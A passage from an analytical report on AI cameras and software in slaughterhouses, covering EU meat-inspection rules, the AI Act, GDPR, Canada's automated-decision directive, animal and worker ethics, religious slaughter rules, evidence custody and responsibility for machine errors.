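| Inspect poultry | Official veterinarian or auxiliary, with help from slaughterhouse staff | Sort the birds, on certain conditions |
| Declare meat unfit for human consumption | Official veterinarian | Recommend a decision |

An auxiliary normally inspects carcasses while the veterinarian is on the premises. The veterinarian may be absent only if there are sufficient guarantees, mainly at small slaughterhouses. Even then, the auxiliary is a trained official, and the rules do not let a veterinarian assign the inspection to a machine in the same way.

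The first row of the table was less clear until recently. EU countries interpreted the rules on food chain information differently, and some let other officials check it. In its 2025 amendment, the European Commission clarified that verifying this information is part of ante-mortem inspection and therefore, in principle, the veterinarian's job. The veterinarian must also take the results into account when inspecting the animal and its carcass. Software can prepare this work by reading farm records, but the veterinarian must still look at its output.

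### Where cameras may do more than assist

Published descriptions of the EU rules on cameras seem to conflict. Hattab and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the law allows computer vision as "a complementary tool in meat inspection", without limiting this to one species. In June 2026, Alban and colleagues wrote that wider use of such systems was "currently only allowed for poultry".

Both descriptions are right because they concern different uses. The regulations have no special rule for cameras, but they specify who must inspect and how much. For pigs and cattle, officials must check the offal and all external surfaces of the carcass, including the body cavities. A camera may help them notice things, but it cannot save them much work because they still have to check every carcass.

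Article 25 of Regulation 2019/627, *Practical arrangements for post-mortem inspection of poultry*, treats poultry differently. It allows officials to inspect only a sample of each flock if the plant has a satisfactory system for separating abnormal birds and meets other conditions. A camera can be part of that system. Most birds may then pass without an official looking at them, which would be unlawful for pigs in Europe and for chickens in America.

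Slaughterhouse staff who assist with poultry inspection must work independently of the production team and follow an official's instructions. It would make sense to hold a camera to the same standard, so that a production manager could not change its threshold on a busy day.

An official must still check each carcass even after a camera has been validated. The Commission will therefore have to change the inspection rules if it agrees to the wider use of cameras for pigs and cattle that Alban and colleagues want.

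### Is inspection software high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements, including human oversight, to AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in the act's Annex III, or because it is part of a product that certain EU safety laws cover.

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive, and food inspection is not on it. Val (2025), in *The EU AI Act and the Food System*, quotes the critical infrastructure entry, which covers water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure but not food.

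A risk-targeting model is not on the Annex III list either, because the list has no entry for choosing which food businesses to inspect. Several entries apply only to systems that evaluate natural persons, a term that includes sole traders but not companies. Even a model that scored only sole traders would not be covered, however. An agency would need to be more careful if it used AI to profile individual suspects in a criminal investigation of food fraud, because the law enforcement entries cover such profiling.

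According to the European Commission, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the Annex III list of high-risk systems. Adding or removing a human reviewer therefore does not change whether it is listed. The Commission adds that the way people work with a system can help to show that it does only narrow or preparatory tasks and qualifies for an exemption. A camera that condemned pigs entirely by itself would not be high-risk under Annex III, but it would be unlawful under the much older principle that an official veterinarian makes that decision.

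The other route, through product safety law, is less clear-cut. It covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a machine, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Val found the scope of the term "safety component" to be an open question. A carcass camera that fails could endanger the health of people who eat the meat.

The European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has narrowed the term. A component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so quality control unrelated to safety does not count. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers health. But a camera mounted beside the line is not usually part of a machine that needs an independent assessment, and meat is not one of the listed products. A sensor that stops a robotic saw when a worker's hand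 comes near is much more likely to qualify.

The amendment also means that most of the AI Act will not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write the AI requirements into the rules on machinery, so the maker of the saw will find its duties on human oversight in those rules.

### Cameras that also watch workers

Video systems for animal welfare are the inspection tools most likely to count as high-risk, because they film people as well as animals. Annex III lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The European Commission reads "monitor" and "evaluate" as alternatives, so systematic monitoring is enough even if it does not affect anyone's pay.

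The draft guidelines exclude systems that an employer uses only to meet legal obligations, and those used only for safety or to protect property. If a slaughterhouse uses software to find clips of badly stunned pigs because the law requires it to check for consciousness, the system would probably be excluded as long as nobody used the clips for anything else. If a manager started ranking stunning operators by their number of alerts, the system would fall under the entry for worker monitoring.

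Many slaughterhouses will be somewhere in between. A plant may have no legal obligation to install the software but do so to satisfy a supermarket or a welfare organisation. It may also want to discipline a worker caught on camera beating a pig. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission should add an example from animal welfare, because the current examples come from offices, delivery companies and financial markets.

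### What Article 14 would require

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

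For welfare video, this would mean that the reviewer can watch the footage before and after an alert instead of seeing only a list of names and scores, knows which kinds of mistreatment the software tends to miss, and can dismiss an alert without a manager's permission.

Article 14's requirements are sensible, but they concern what reviewers are able to do, not how often they catch the software's mistakes. A reviewer could have every power in the article and still miss most of them. A provider could get stronger evidence by testing reviewers with planted clips, but Article 14 does not explicitly require this.

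A carcass camera is not normally high-risk, but plants that use one still have an AI literacy duty under the act. The European Parliament and Council rewrote the article on AI literacy in 2026. It now requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they work with, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Showing operators examples of contamination that the camera missed would be an inexpensive way to start.

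### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Date in force after the amendment |
|---|---|
| AI for a use listed in Annex III, such as worker monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
| AI intended for public authorities that was already on the market | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

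If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a worker-monitoring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance. A private slaughterhouse could therefore spend many years using a welfare camera from 2027 without the oversight features in Article 14. However, this kind of software usually needs regular retraining, and a significant design change would end the exemption.

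### When data protection law applies

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR does not give rights to animals or companies, so Article 22 does not cover most condemnations.

Article 22 would most clearly apply to a worker whom a plant automatically suspended because of a welfare alert. A farmer who trades as an individual might also have a claim if software condemned a whole batch, or cut the payment for it, without any human decision. The loss of one pig, or a score that only puts a sole trader's shop on next month's inspection list, is probably not significant enough. An automatic order to close the shop would certainly qualify.

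Article 22 has exceptions, for example when the automated decision is necessary for a contract. The person affected can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. An organisation also cannot avoid the article just by having somebody sign off on the computer's output. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. If a plant manager suspended every worker with a high alert score, a court might likewise treat the score as an automated decision.

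The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits significant automated decisions more widely than EU law does, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. When such a decision is made without "meaningful human involvement", people keep the right to an explanation, to human intervention and to challenge the decision. A manager who approves suspensions without watching the video has probably not been meaningfully involved.

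### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies. It suits inspection better than the AI Act or the GDPR because its scope is not limited to listed uses or to personal data. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, and decisions about businesses as well as individuals. It therefore applies to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's model for ranking food plants, even though officials still plan the visits. However, the directive is a government policy and has less force than an act of parliament.

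Before using a system, an agency must assess its likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment, and assign the system to one of four levels.

| Level | Typical effects | Can the system decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | No, a person must make the final decision |
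| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | No, a person must make the final decision |

It makes sense for the degree of human control over inspection decisions to depend on how easily they can be reversed. A model could reasonably move a routine visit from May to June without human approval, but it should not withdraw a plant's licence without it.

The level also depends on whose interests the agency considers. A low risk score seems harmless to the plant, which avoids a visit, and the agency can change the score next year. But the score can also mean that nobody discovers a missing precaution against *Listeria* until people who ate the plant's food have died. An agency assessing a risk-targeting model should therefore consider those people too, which would probably put decisions to leave a plant uninspected for years at level III or IV.

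## What ethical concerns does AI in slaughterhouses raise for animals and workers?

The AI Act and the GDPR give slaughterhouse workers rights, but their employer usually owns the cameras that film them. Neither law gives rights to pigs, even though they have the most at stake when stunning fails.

### Why animals belong in AI ethics

*Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI ethics is wrong to focus mostly on harm to people. Its co-authors include the philosopher Peter Singer and Tse Yip Fai, who have both pressed for AI ethics to include animals. The argument starts from sentience, the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and Hagendorff and colleagues hold that similar interests deserve equal weight regardless of species. They call giving an interest less weight because of species alone "speciesism",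 and consider it as arbitrary as racism.

People who don't give animals and humans equal weight can still take harm to animals seriously. In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2023) assume only that sentient animals matter for their own sake, and leave open how much. They divide the harm AI can do to animals into five kinds. The table applies these categories to slaughter, using invented examples.

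| Kind of harm | Example in a slaughterhouse |
|---|---|
| Intentional and condemned | A manager uses alerts to find clips of beatings and deletes them |
| Intentional but socially accepted | Software lets the plant kill more animals an hour |
| Unintentional and direct | A sensor classes a conscious pig as unconscious |
| Unintentional and indirect | Staff who watch screens stop noticing frightened animals |
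| Forgone benefit | Developers build tools to grade meat instead of better sensors for consciousness |

Coghlan and Parker also take no position on whether a painless death harms an animal. Some philosophers think it does not, because animals have no plans that death would cut short, while others think it does, because the animal loses all the good experiences it would have had. On the second view, even perfect monitoring would not prevent most of the harm of slaughter.

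### The case for watching every animal

Supporters of AI monitoring, such as Eyes on Animals, point out that software can review all the footage, whereas human reviewers usually watch only a random selection and find even that exhausting. If staff act on the results, they can re-stun animals that are still conscious sooner and repair ramps where pigs keep slipping. Workers also have a reason not to beat animals if they expect to be caught.

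Research on crime gives the deterrence argument some support. Faunalytics' *Using CCTV Cameras To Monitor Slaughterhouses*, a summary of work by the research group Animal Ask, describes a study in which cameras in car parks and residential areas were associated with less crime only where somebody actively monitored them and other deterrents were in place. Many slaughterhouse cameras have nobody watching them closely, and software could partly make up for that.

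Official veterinarians in the United Kingdom and Ireland also reported, in the survey *Job satisfaction and animal welfare at slaughter*, that cameras had contributed to a fall in welfare breaches. They were giving their impressions rather than counting breaches, and their answers concerned cameras in general, not AI. Still, the case for monitoring is good when the harm is visible, forbidden and easy to correct, such as a worker pushing an electric goad into a pig's face.

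### Suffering that breaks no rule

Much of the suffering at slaughter is legal. Research cited by Fonseca, De Groeve and colleagues in *The suppression of moral engagement in consumer responses to animal slaughter* found that carbon dioxide causes pigs breathing difficulty, panic and pain before they lose consciousness. A plant that uses the required gas concentration and exposure time can have no recorded violations even though every pig struggles to breathe.

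Software that looks for departures from normal practice will miss suffering that is part of normal practice. AI4Animals, for example, finds "potential deviations" partly by turning video into maps of movement, according to Deloitte's *A collaborative journey* (2025). Such a map makes it easy to spot a pig lying still while the others walk on, but not a whole group suffering in the expected way.

Tests that compare AI with human observers have the same limitation, because even perfect agreement can't rule out a kind of suffering that neither was looking for. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Observation* examined cattle handling and slaughter. The test used 112 video clips from a British plant and covered stunning, electric prods, falls, crowded pens and questionable handling, according to *Modernizing Livestock Operations*, a 2026 review. The researchers measured agreement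 with the Jaccard index, which is the number of events that both the AI and the person identified divided by the number that at least one of them identified. If both found the same eight events and each found two more that the other missed, the index would be 8/12, or 0.67. A score of 1 would mean they had identified exactly the same events.

Coghlan and Parker worry that such measurements could come to define animal welfare, because continuous automatic data look objective. Researchers quoted by Sentient Media would rather spend money on preventing pain on farms than on detecting it, because its causes, such as disease, poor housing and painful routine procedures, are already well known.

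Sensors may add little to what is already known about chronic, predictable suffering, but they could be very useful for helping a worker find which of the day's 3,000 pigs are still conscious after a bad stun. Cameras also record lawful suffering, such as escape attempts and gasping during gas stunning. A plant could use software to count these and publish the counts next to its violations. This would give lawmakers evidence about the stunning method itself, although a plant has little reason to collect it voluntarily.

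### Whose view of animals does the software learn?

Hagendorff and colleagues define speciesist bias in AI as a pattern that software learns from data in which people already discriminate against some animals. They fear that AI will make this discrimination harder to change by building it into widely used technology. In a slaughterhouse, the bias could enter through the labels in the training data. If annotators label hard shoves as normal handling because every plant they know handles pigs that way, the software will too.

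Researchers have measured this bias most directly in language models. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 speciesist statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often (49%) than for meat (28%), much as Western societies do. When asked to write text, they often rationalised harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals.

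Whether 34% is too low depends on the reader's ethics. Someone who thinks eating meat is acceptable would expect a sensible model to approve of most such statements. Treating farmed animals differently from other animals is harder to defend, because a pig can suffer as much as a dog. In other tests, the models showed no preference between humans and animals with equal mental capacities, so their answers do not simply reflect contempt for animals.

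In December 2025, Nautilus' *AI's innate bias against animals* reported that GPT-5.1 listed animal welfare among the world's ten most pressing ethical issues in six of ten attempts, but never in the top three. Newer models may answer differently. This kind of bias doesn't apply to cameras that inspect carcasses, but it would matter if a plant used a language model to summarise welfare incidents, because the summary could make an animal's distress sound routine.

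### Faster lines

Better monitoring could also help a plant kill more animals. Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Argus* (2025), a trade promotion for a Dutch monitoring system, advertises "responsible and efficient operations". In the earlier example, 30 of the 3,000 pigs a plant kills each day (1%) are still conscious after stunning. If monitoring cuts the share to 0.8% and the plant uses its better record to justify killing 4,000 a day, the number still conscious rises to 32, even though the plant could truthfully advertise a 20% improvement.

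AI that detects trouble early could let a slaughterhouse operate closer to the point where handling breaks down. Farming offers a precedent. *AI can help animal advocacy more than it can help industrial farming* recounts the philosopher Bernard Rollin's argument that technology broke the link between an animal's welfare and its productivity. Farmers once lost money if they kept animals in terrible conditions, because the animals fell ill. Antibiotics and ventilation then let animals survive and produce in places that would once have killed them.

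The Australian trial is a counterexample. AMPC reports that the slower line and modified restraint led to far fewer dropped carcasses, and monitoring let managers see the improvement. But a plant under less pressure from regulators might use the same data to run its line faster.

The extra 1,000 pigs in the example might have been slaughtered at another plant anyway, so the effect on the national total depends on demand. The total could rise if faster lines make meat cheaper, as the American meat industry itself argues they do. A regulator could address much of the problem by requiring monitoring at current line speeds, without accepting it as a reason to allow faster ones, and by requiring plants to report the number of badly stunned animals as well as the percentage.

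### Reassured buyers

Plants have commercial reasons to install cameras, but when the French government gave slaughterhouses two years to do so voluntarily, only three out of 934 did, according to Faunalytics. In Wales, where grants are available and some certification schemes require cameras, plants with cameras slaughter more than 97% of chickens and 90% of animals killed for red meat. Buyers' standards can evidently lead plants to install cameras, but they may not change how animals are treated, since a shopper who sees a welfare label cannot tell whether anyone acts on the AI alerts.

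AMPC warns regulators and certification bodies not to treat the presence of AI or cameras as proof that a plant is well run. Yet one aim of its own trial was to produce a public case study of how objective measures can transform "business culture and public perception". An independent review also assessed the plant's management, but AMPC planned to attach it only to the confidential version of the final report.

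A certification scheme could make its label more accurate by basing it on results. It could require an outside auditor to measure how often animals are conscious after stunning, how many alerts the software misses and how quickly staff respond. A plant with poor results would lose the label, regardless of how many cameras it had. Reassuring buyers is a problem only when the reassurance is unjustified, and a buyer who chooses meat from a plant with better stunning does the animals some good.

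### Improving a practice that critics want to end

For people who think it is wrong to kill animals for food, effective AI monitoring may be a problem because removing the worst abuses would also remove the scandals that make people question the industry. Coghlan and Parker warn that AI could "lock in" industrial farming by making it more efficient. A company that has spent millions on a modern plant also has more reason to keep it running for decades.

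In *CCTV cameras in slaughterhouses*, Animal Ask concludes that campaigns for slaughterhouse cameras probably do less good than other campaigns. It points out that cameras can only reduce existing violations and that slaughter takes up a very small part of an animal's life. A pig that lives for six months, for example, spends about 0.5% of its life at the slaughterhouse if it is there for one day.

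But suffering at slaughter can be extreme, so its share of a lifetime's suffering may be much larger than 0.5%. And Animal Ask's conclusion is about where campaigners should spend their effort, so it isn't a reason for a plant to refuse a sensor that would spare its pigs pain.

The lock-in argument depends on the prediction that treating animals better today will prolong the industry, but nobody has tested this well. Reform could also get people used to taking animals' interests seriously, which might lead them to demand more. Given this uncertainty, it seems wrong to leave animals bleeding while conscious in the hope that outrage will help later animals. Critics can reasonably support sensors that detect failed stuns while opposing public subsidies for technology that mainly makes meat cheaper.

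### Does distance make killing easier to ignore?

The philosopher Tomaž Grušovnik has developed the argument about moral distance furthest, in *Automation of Violence and the Disappearance of Moral Responsibility* (2019), which begins with war. Most people are reluctant to kill at close range, but artillery crews and bomber pilots, who cannot see their victims, fire much more readily. Automated targeting adds another kind of distance because people can attribute the decision to an algorithm, which cannot bear guilt. Grušovnik expects this to make the use of force more likely.

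On this argument, a person who supervises a slaughter robot from a control room will find killing easier than a person with a knife. Grušovnik and Blaznik (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, robótica y matanza de animales*, accept that robots can relieve butchers of moral stress, but still regard automated slaughter as a dystopia because machines could kill animals endlessly without anyone having to bear the guilt.

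Grušovnik's evidence from war is open to doubt. It relies on the claim that 80–85% of soldiers in traditional battles, including those of the Second World War, did not fire at the enemy. The Second World War figures come from the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, and later historians have seriously questioned how he collected them. Slaughterhouse workers also already kill thousands of animals at close range, so they may have little reluctance left for a screen to remove.

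Distance may matter more for consumers, who rarely see slaughter. Fonseca and colleagues showed 392 British meat eaters one of four pictures: a chicken or pig bleeding after slaughter, or a chicken drumstick or pork chop. Seeing slaughter had no direct effect on their willingness to replace meat, but it had an indirect effect. People who saw slaughter perceived more harm in eating meat and were more likely to believe that they could prevent it, and these beliefs were associated with greater willingness. The indirect effect was stronger for pigs than for chickens, and weaker among people who were very attached to meat.

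The participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the experiment cannot prove that one belief caused the next. It also did not measure what anyone later ate. The results suggest that hiding slaughter makes it somewhat easier to accept, but high walls already hide it effectively, and AI would add little to that.

AI can bring some people closer to the animals. A manager who never visited the stunning area may now have to watch clips from it every day. But more contact is lost on the floor if cameras replace people who used to walk among the animals. Coghlan and Parker call this estrangement, and fear that people will lose chances to notice what an individual animal needs. Faunalytics' *Automated Pain Detection In Farmed Animals* similarly warns that ignoring animals in AI ethics could weaken empathy and reinforce the view of them as resources.

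Some people object to automated killing regardless of its effects. *Moral justification requires human agency* (Hall, 2025) argues that human involvement in such decisions must stay visible even if a machine would produce a better outcome. *AI factory farming and intuitive moral responses*, a forum post, reports that people who ate meat often reacted with disgust to the idea of slaughter without any human present, and asks why that should make a moral difference to them. It makes no difference to the animal, since a pig is better off with a machine that stuns accurately than with a tired person who misses.

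### Does automation protect workers from psychological harm?

Fonseca and colleagues cite several studies that link slaughter work to symptoms of post-traumatic stress, depression and aggression. Some workers feel guilt or shame and cope by detaching emotionally. Grušovnik expects automation to reduce this trauma and physical injuries.

That is plausible, but a link between the job and poor mental health does not show that killing is the cause. Slaughterhouse work is also often badly paid, repetitive and dangerous, and people who take it may already have had difficult lives. Comparing workers in the same plant before and after it automated stunning and bleeding would be much more informative, but neither Grušovnik nor Fonseca and colleagues make that comparison.

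The benefit also depends on what the plant automates. A robot that cuts blood vessels spares a worker from doing it several thousand times a day, but when a plant installs a camera, a person still does the killing. The camera may also create a distressing new job, because someone who watches only the clips that software selects may see one botched stun after another, while random footage shows mostly ordinary handling. Plants should limit the hours each person spends reviewing these clips and offer reviewers support.

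Automation could protect workers but also make slaughter easier for everyone else to ignore. Even so, it would be very hard to justify keeping workers in a traumatic job to remind consumers where meat comes from, when there are less harmful ways to do that, such as publishing slaughterhouse footage.

### Religious slaughter

Some religious laws require a human slaughterer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In Jewish slaughter, or shechita, a trained and observant Jew cuts the animal's throat with a flawless blade. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, forbids the meat if a falling knife happens to cut the animal's throat correctly, because the Torah permits people to eat what they themselves have slaughtered.

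The Talmud, which expands on the Mishnah, discusses slaughter with a knife fixed to a wheel. The slaughter can be valid if a person turns the wheel, but not if running water does. The possible exception is the first turn after a person releases the water, because that turn still comes from the person's force, while later turns come from the water. The Shulchan Aruch, a sixteenth-century code, accepts the first turn only after the fact, so a plant could not plan to slaughter this way. A motorised blade is much like the waterwheel, and a robot that chooses when to cut is even further removed from human force.

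Islamic law emphasizes intention and the invocation of God's name. The slaughterer is normally a sane Muslim who intends the slaughter and invokes God, although many jurists also accept meat from Jewish and Christian slaughterers. The Quran forbids eating meat over which nobody has pronounced God's name. Jurists disagree about whether the meat is permitted if the slaughterer forgets, but software cannot intend an act of worship or believe in God. Playing a recording does not solve this, because nobody is invoking God.

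Muslim authorities disagree about whether slaughter by machine is acceptable, even when a person controls the machine. In 1997 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists, allowed mechanical slaughter of poultry if it met the usual conditions. Under its ruling, one invocation can cover a continuous run of birds, but the slaughterer must repeat it after an interruption. Other authorities, including Britain's Halal Monitoring Committee, require slaughter by hand. Even under the academy's more permissive ruling, software should not restart the blade after a stoppage until the slaughterer has repeated the invocation.

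Machines could still do much of the surrounding work. A camera could look for nicks in a knife before the slaughterer checks it by hand, or show whether a cut was complete. EU law requires staff to check that an animal slaughtered without stunning has lost consciousness before they release it from restraint, and software could warn them if they are about to release it too early. For kosher meat, an examiner also feels the lungs for adhesions, which a camera could point out but not feel. Religious authorities have to decide whether these aids are acceptable.

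### Filming people all day

A camera on the stunning area films the same few workers for their whole shift. Protecting animals is a good reason to film there, but it does not justify using the footage to time toilet breaks or find out who talks to the union. Even a software vendor's blog post, *AI detection of improper slaughter line behaviour via sensors*, concedes that round-the-clock cameras expose workers to surveillance, and recommends clear published policies.

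Plants can make monitoring less intrusive without losing much of its value. Software can blur faces until a reviewer has confirmed a serious incident, and cameras should not be installed in changing rooms. The plant should tell workers what the software looks for, since monitoring cannot deter them from doing things they do not know are forbidden. Unions or elected representatives should have a say before the system is installed, because workers who object on their own can usually only quit.

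Using alerts to discipline workers raises a harder problem, because an alert shows what happened but often not why. AMPC saw differences in operators' stunning results as a way to identify who needed retraining, but the Australian trial's daily figures show how easily a plant could blame the wrong person. On 13 October 2025, the busiest day with 3,937 animals, 6.8% of stuns had a duration failure, compared with 2.6% on the other seven days. An operator who worked only that day would look more than twice as bad as one who worked only the other days.

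High volume may have caused the failures on the bad day, although the second-busiest day had one of the lowest failure rates. A worn electrode, a difficult group of animals or a poor operator could also have caused them. Before disciplining anyone, a manager should compare operators on the same equipment, at the same line speed and with the same kind of animal. The worker should be able to see the clip and the machine's records, and to ask how fast the line was running. If several operators have more failures whenever the line speeds up, the plant should slow the line instead of retraining them one by one.

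Unfair discipline could also harm animals. Faunalytics notes that some studies link bad working environments to more animal suffering. A worker who expects punishment for every alert may hide a failed stun instead of calling for help. When disciplining workers, plants should distinguish deliberate beatings from honest mistakes that workers report and correct.

### Skills and jobs

Handling animals well takes judgement. An experienced worker can tell when a pig is about to turn back, and can step aside before it does. If software sets the timing for moving each group, workers may get less practice at making these judgements and have less freedom to act on them. Coghlan and Parker describe a similar danger on contract farms, where AI could direct the farmer almost as closely as it manages the animals. They compare this to work in an Amazon warehouse.

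Plants that install robots or cameras may also employ fewer people. Losing a dangerous job can be a relief or a disaster, depending on whether the worker finds a better one. Slaughterhouses are often in places with few other large employers, and many of their workers are migrants, who may find it especially hard to find other work. Because the company saves on wages, it should pay for retraining and give workers early notice. It should also keep enough skilled people to run the line safely by hand when a machine fails.

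### When the plant holds the evidence against itself

The plant normally owns the cameras and stores the footage, but its contract with a vendor may let the vendor use the footage too, for example to train software. Even when the plant owns the footage, workers can generally ask for a copy of any that shows them under the GDPR, as long as this does not violate other people's privacy. Official veterinarians also need access for enforcement. *Artificial intelligence and animal farming* (2026), a study of how AI might develop in the sector, recommends better guidance on sharing data.

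Countries differ in how much control over video monitoring they leave to the plant. According to Faunalytics, England and Scotland require plants to keep footage for 90 days and Spain for 30. Spain's rules forbid blind spots, but the Netherlands' rules do not. Israel has gone furthest, with all footage going live to the agriculture ministry.

A plant that deletes footage quickly can destroy evidence before anyone asks for it. A worker who is dismissed in March and consults a lawyer in May may find that footage showing a faulty stunner no longer exists. The plant should keep every clip that leads to an alert, a complaint or a disciplinary case until the matter is closed, even if it deletes the rest after 30 or 90 days.

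A company that could lose its licence because of a recording should also not hold the only copy. English plants have lost footage after officials requested it, and although some of those losses may have been innocent, it is hard to tell. AMPC found that plants in the industry often share passwords and control access informally, and it lists tampering by insiders among the risks. If managers share a password, the system's records cannot show which of them deleted a clip.

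AMPC's trial stored footage on the plant's own server, partly because the industry prefers local control. This protects workers from leaks and makes the system less dependent on an internet connection, but it also leaves the plant in control of the evidence. Sending all footage to the government, as Israel does, removes that control but puts workers under far more state surveillance. It also achieves little unless officials have time to watch the footage.

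As a compromise, the plant could keep the video but send the authority a digital fingerprint of each hour's recording, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later changed a single frame, the code would no longer match, and if anyone deleted the file, the authority would have a code without a recording. The authority should also receive numbered alerts as they occur, so that a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence. Neither measure would reveal that somebody had turned a camera to the wall before a beating, so officials would still have to check the cameras in person.

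The company that supplies the monitoring should not also assess the results, as it did in the Australian trial. Even the software vendor recommends separating the two roles in its blog post. An official or independent auditor should be able to choose which hours to review without telling the plant in advance. Workers need a similar right to request footage, because a recording that shows a worker hitting a pig may also show a supervisor ordering the team to go faster.

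## Should a person remain accountable for the final decision?

Whether a person should remain accountable for the final decision depends on what "accountable" means, because people use the word in at least four senses. A worker who hits a pig and the supervisor who was rushing the team can both be responsible, but in different ways. Responsibility can also take different forms when an AI camera system clears a diseased carcass and a veterinarian signs off on it.

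### Cause, explanation, liability and power

Suppose a worker forgets to wipe a splash off the lens, the splash hides an abscess, the camera clears the carcass, and the veterinarian lets it pass. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. By that test, the splash, the worker and the veterinarian all helped to cause the mistake. Causing a bad outcome cannot be enough for blame, because the splash is a cause and cannot be blamed.

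Having to explain a decision is different from being at fault for it, because a veterinarian owes the farmer an explanation even for a correct condemnation. Officials also have to answer to the public. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes this as a duty to justify one's conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, such as a parliamentary committee.

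Liability determines who pays compensation or faces punishment. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. But the law can also make an employer pay for an employee's negligence, or a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if nobody was careless.

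A person needs time and information, as well as authority, to change an outcome. An inspector on a fast chicken line has the authority to reject any bird, but hardly any time to use it.

Software can cause an outcome, but Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act differently and no legal system treats it as a person. If a plant blames its camera for a mistake, somebody still has to find out which people or organisations are responsible.

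### Who is to blame when a learning machine errs?

One argument for keeping a human decision-maker is that there may otherwise be nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently. With ordinary products, control passes from the manufacturer to the user. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither case, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict how its behaviour will change. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed, and calls this the responsibility gap.

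Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons that attack the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the army about this risk, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing a machine is pointless if it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks using such weapons would be wrong, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened. The family of someone who died from contaminated meat could reasonably expect to know this too.

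The gap is much narrower in a slaughterhouse. The Danish carcass cameras learn only when their developers retrain them, so the developers can test each version before a plant uses it. Nobody can predict which contaminated carcasses a camera will miss, but test results for the 2024 version show that it misses about two thirds of them. Matthias objects that statistics are no guarantee against errors and therefore don't help to assign responsibility. That is right about a single carcass, but whoever chose to use the camera despite its error rate can be asked to justify that choice. Sparrow accepts similar reasoning for artillery, where the officer who orders the firing takes responsibility for the risk that a shell will land off target.

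The argument also doesn't show that the responsible person must be the one on the line. Matthias considers human checking in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, and rejects it because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. This goes too far, since radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it. But Matthias is right that human checking doesn't solve the problem where there are too few experts or they have too little time to check.

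### Reasons, appeals and public power

Condemning a carcass destroys someone's property, so the owner should be able to learn why and object. In September 2014, the Cleveland Meat Company bought a bull at auction in Darlington for £1,361.20, according to the UK Supreme Court. The official veterinarian passed the animal as fit for slaughter. An inspector then found three abscesses in the carcass, as Food Safety News' *Court dismisses appeal against FSA in meat inspection case* (2022) reports, and the veterinarian declared the meat unfit.

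The company disputed this, arguing that the Food Standards Agency should have used a procedure under the Food Safety Act 1990 that would have let a magistrate decide. The case ended in December 2021, more than seven years after the auction. The decision belongs to the official veterinarian, acting for the agency, according to *Supreme Court says FSA is arbiter of whether meat is fit*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The Food Standards Agency reported that the court also held that there must be a right of appeal, but that judicial review was enough. In a judicial review, a judge mainly considers whether the official acted lawfully and does not inspect the meat again.

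American poultry law offers a more practical remedy. Under *Title 21, Food and Drugs*, a plant that appeals a condemnation keeps the marked carcasses apart until another inspection. It pays for that inspection only if the government considers the appeal frivolous.

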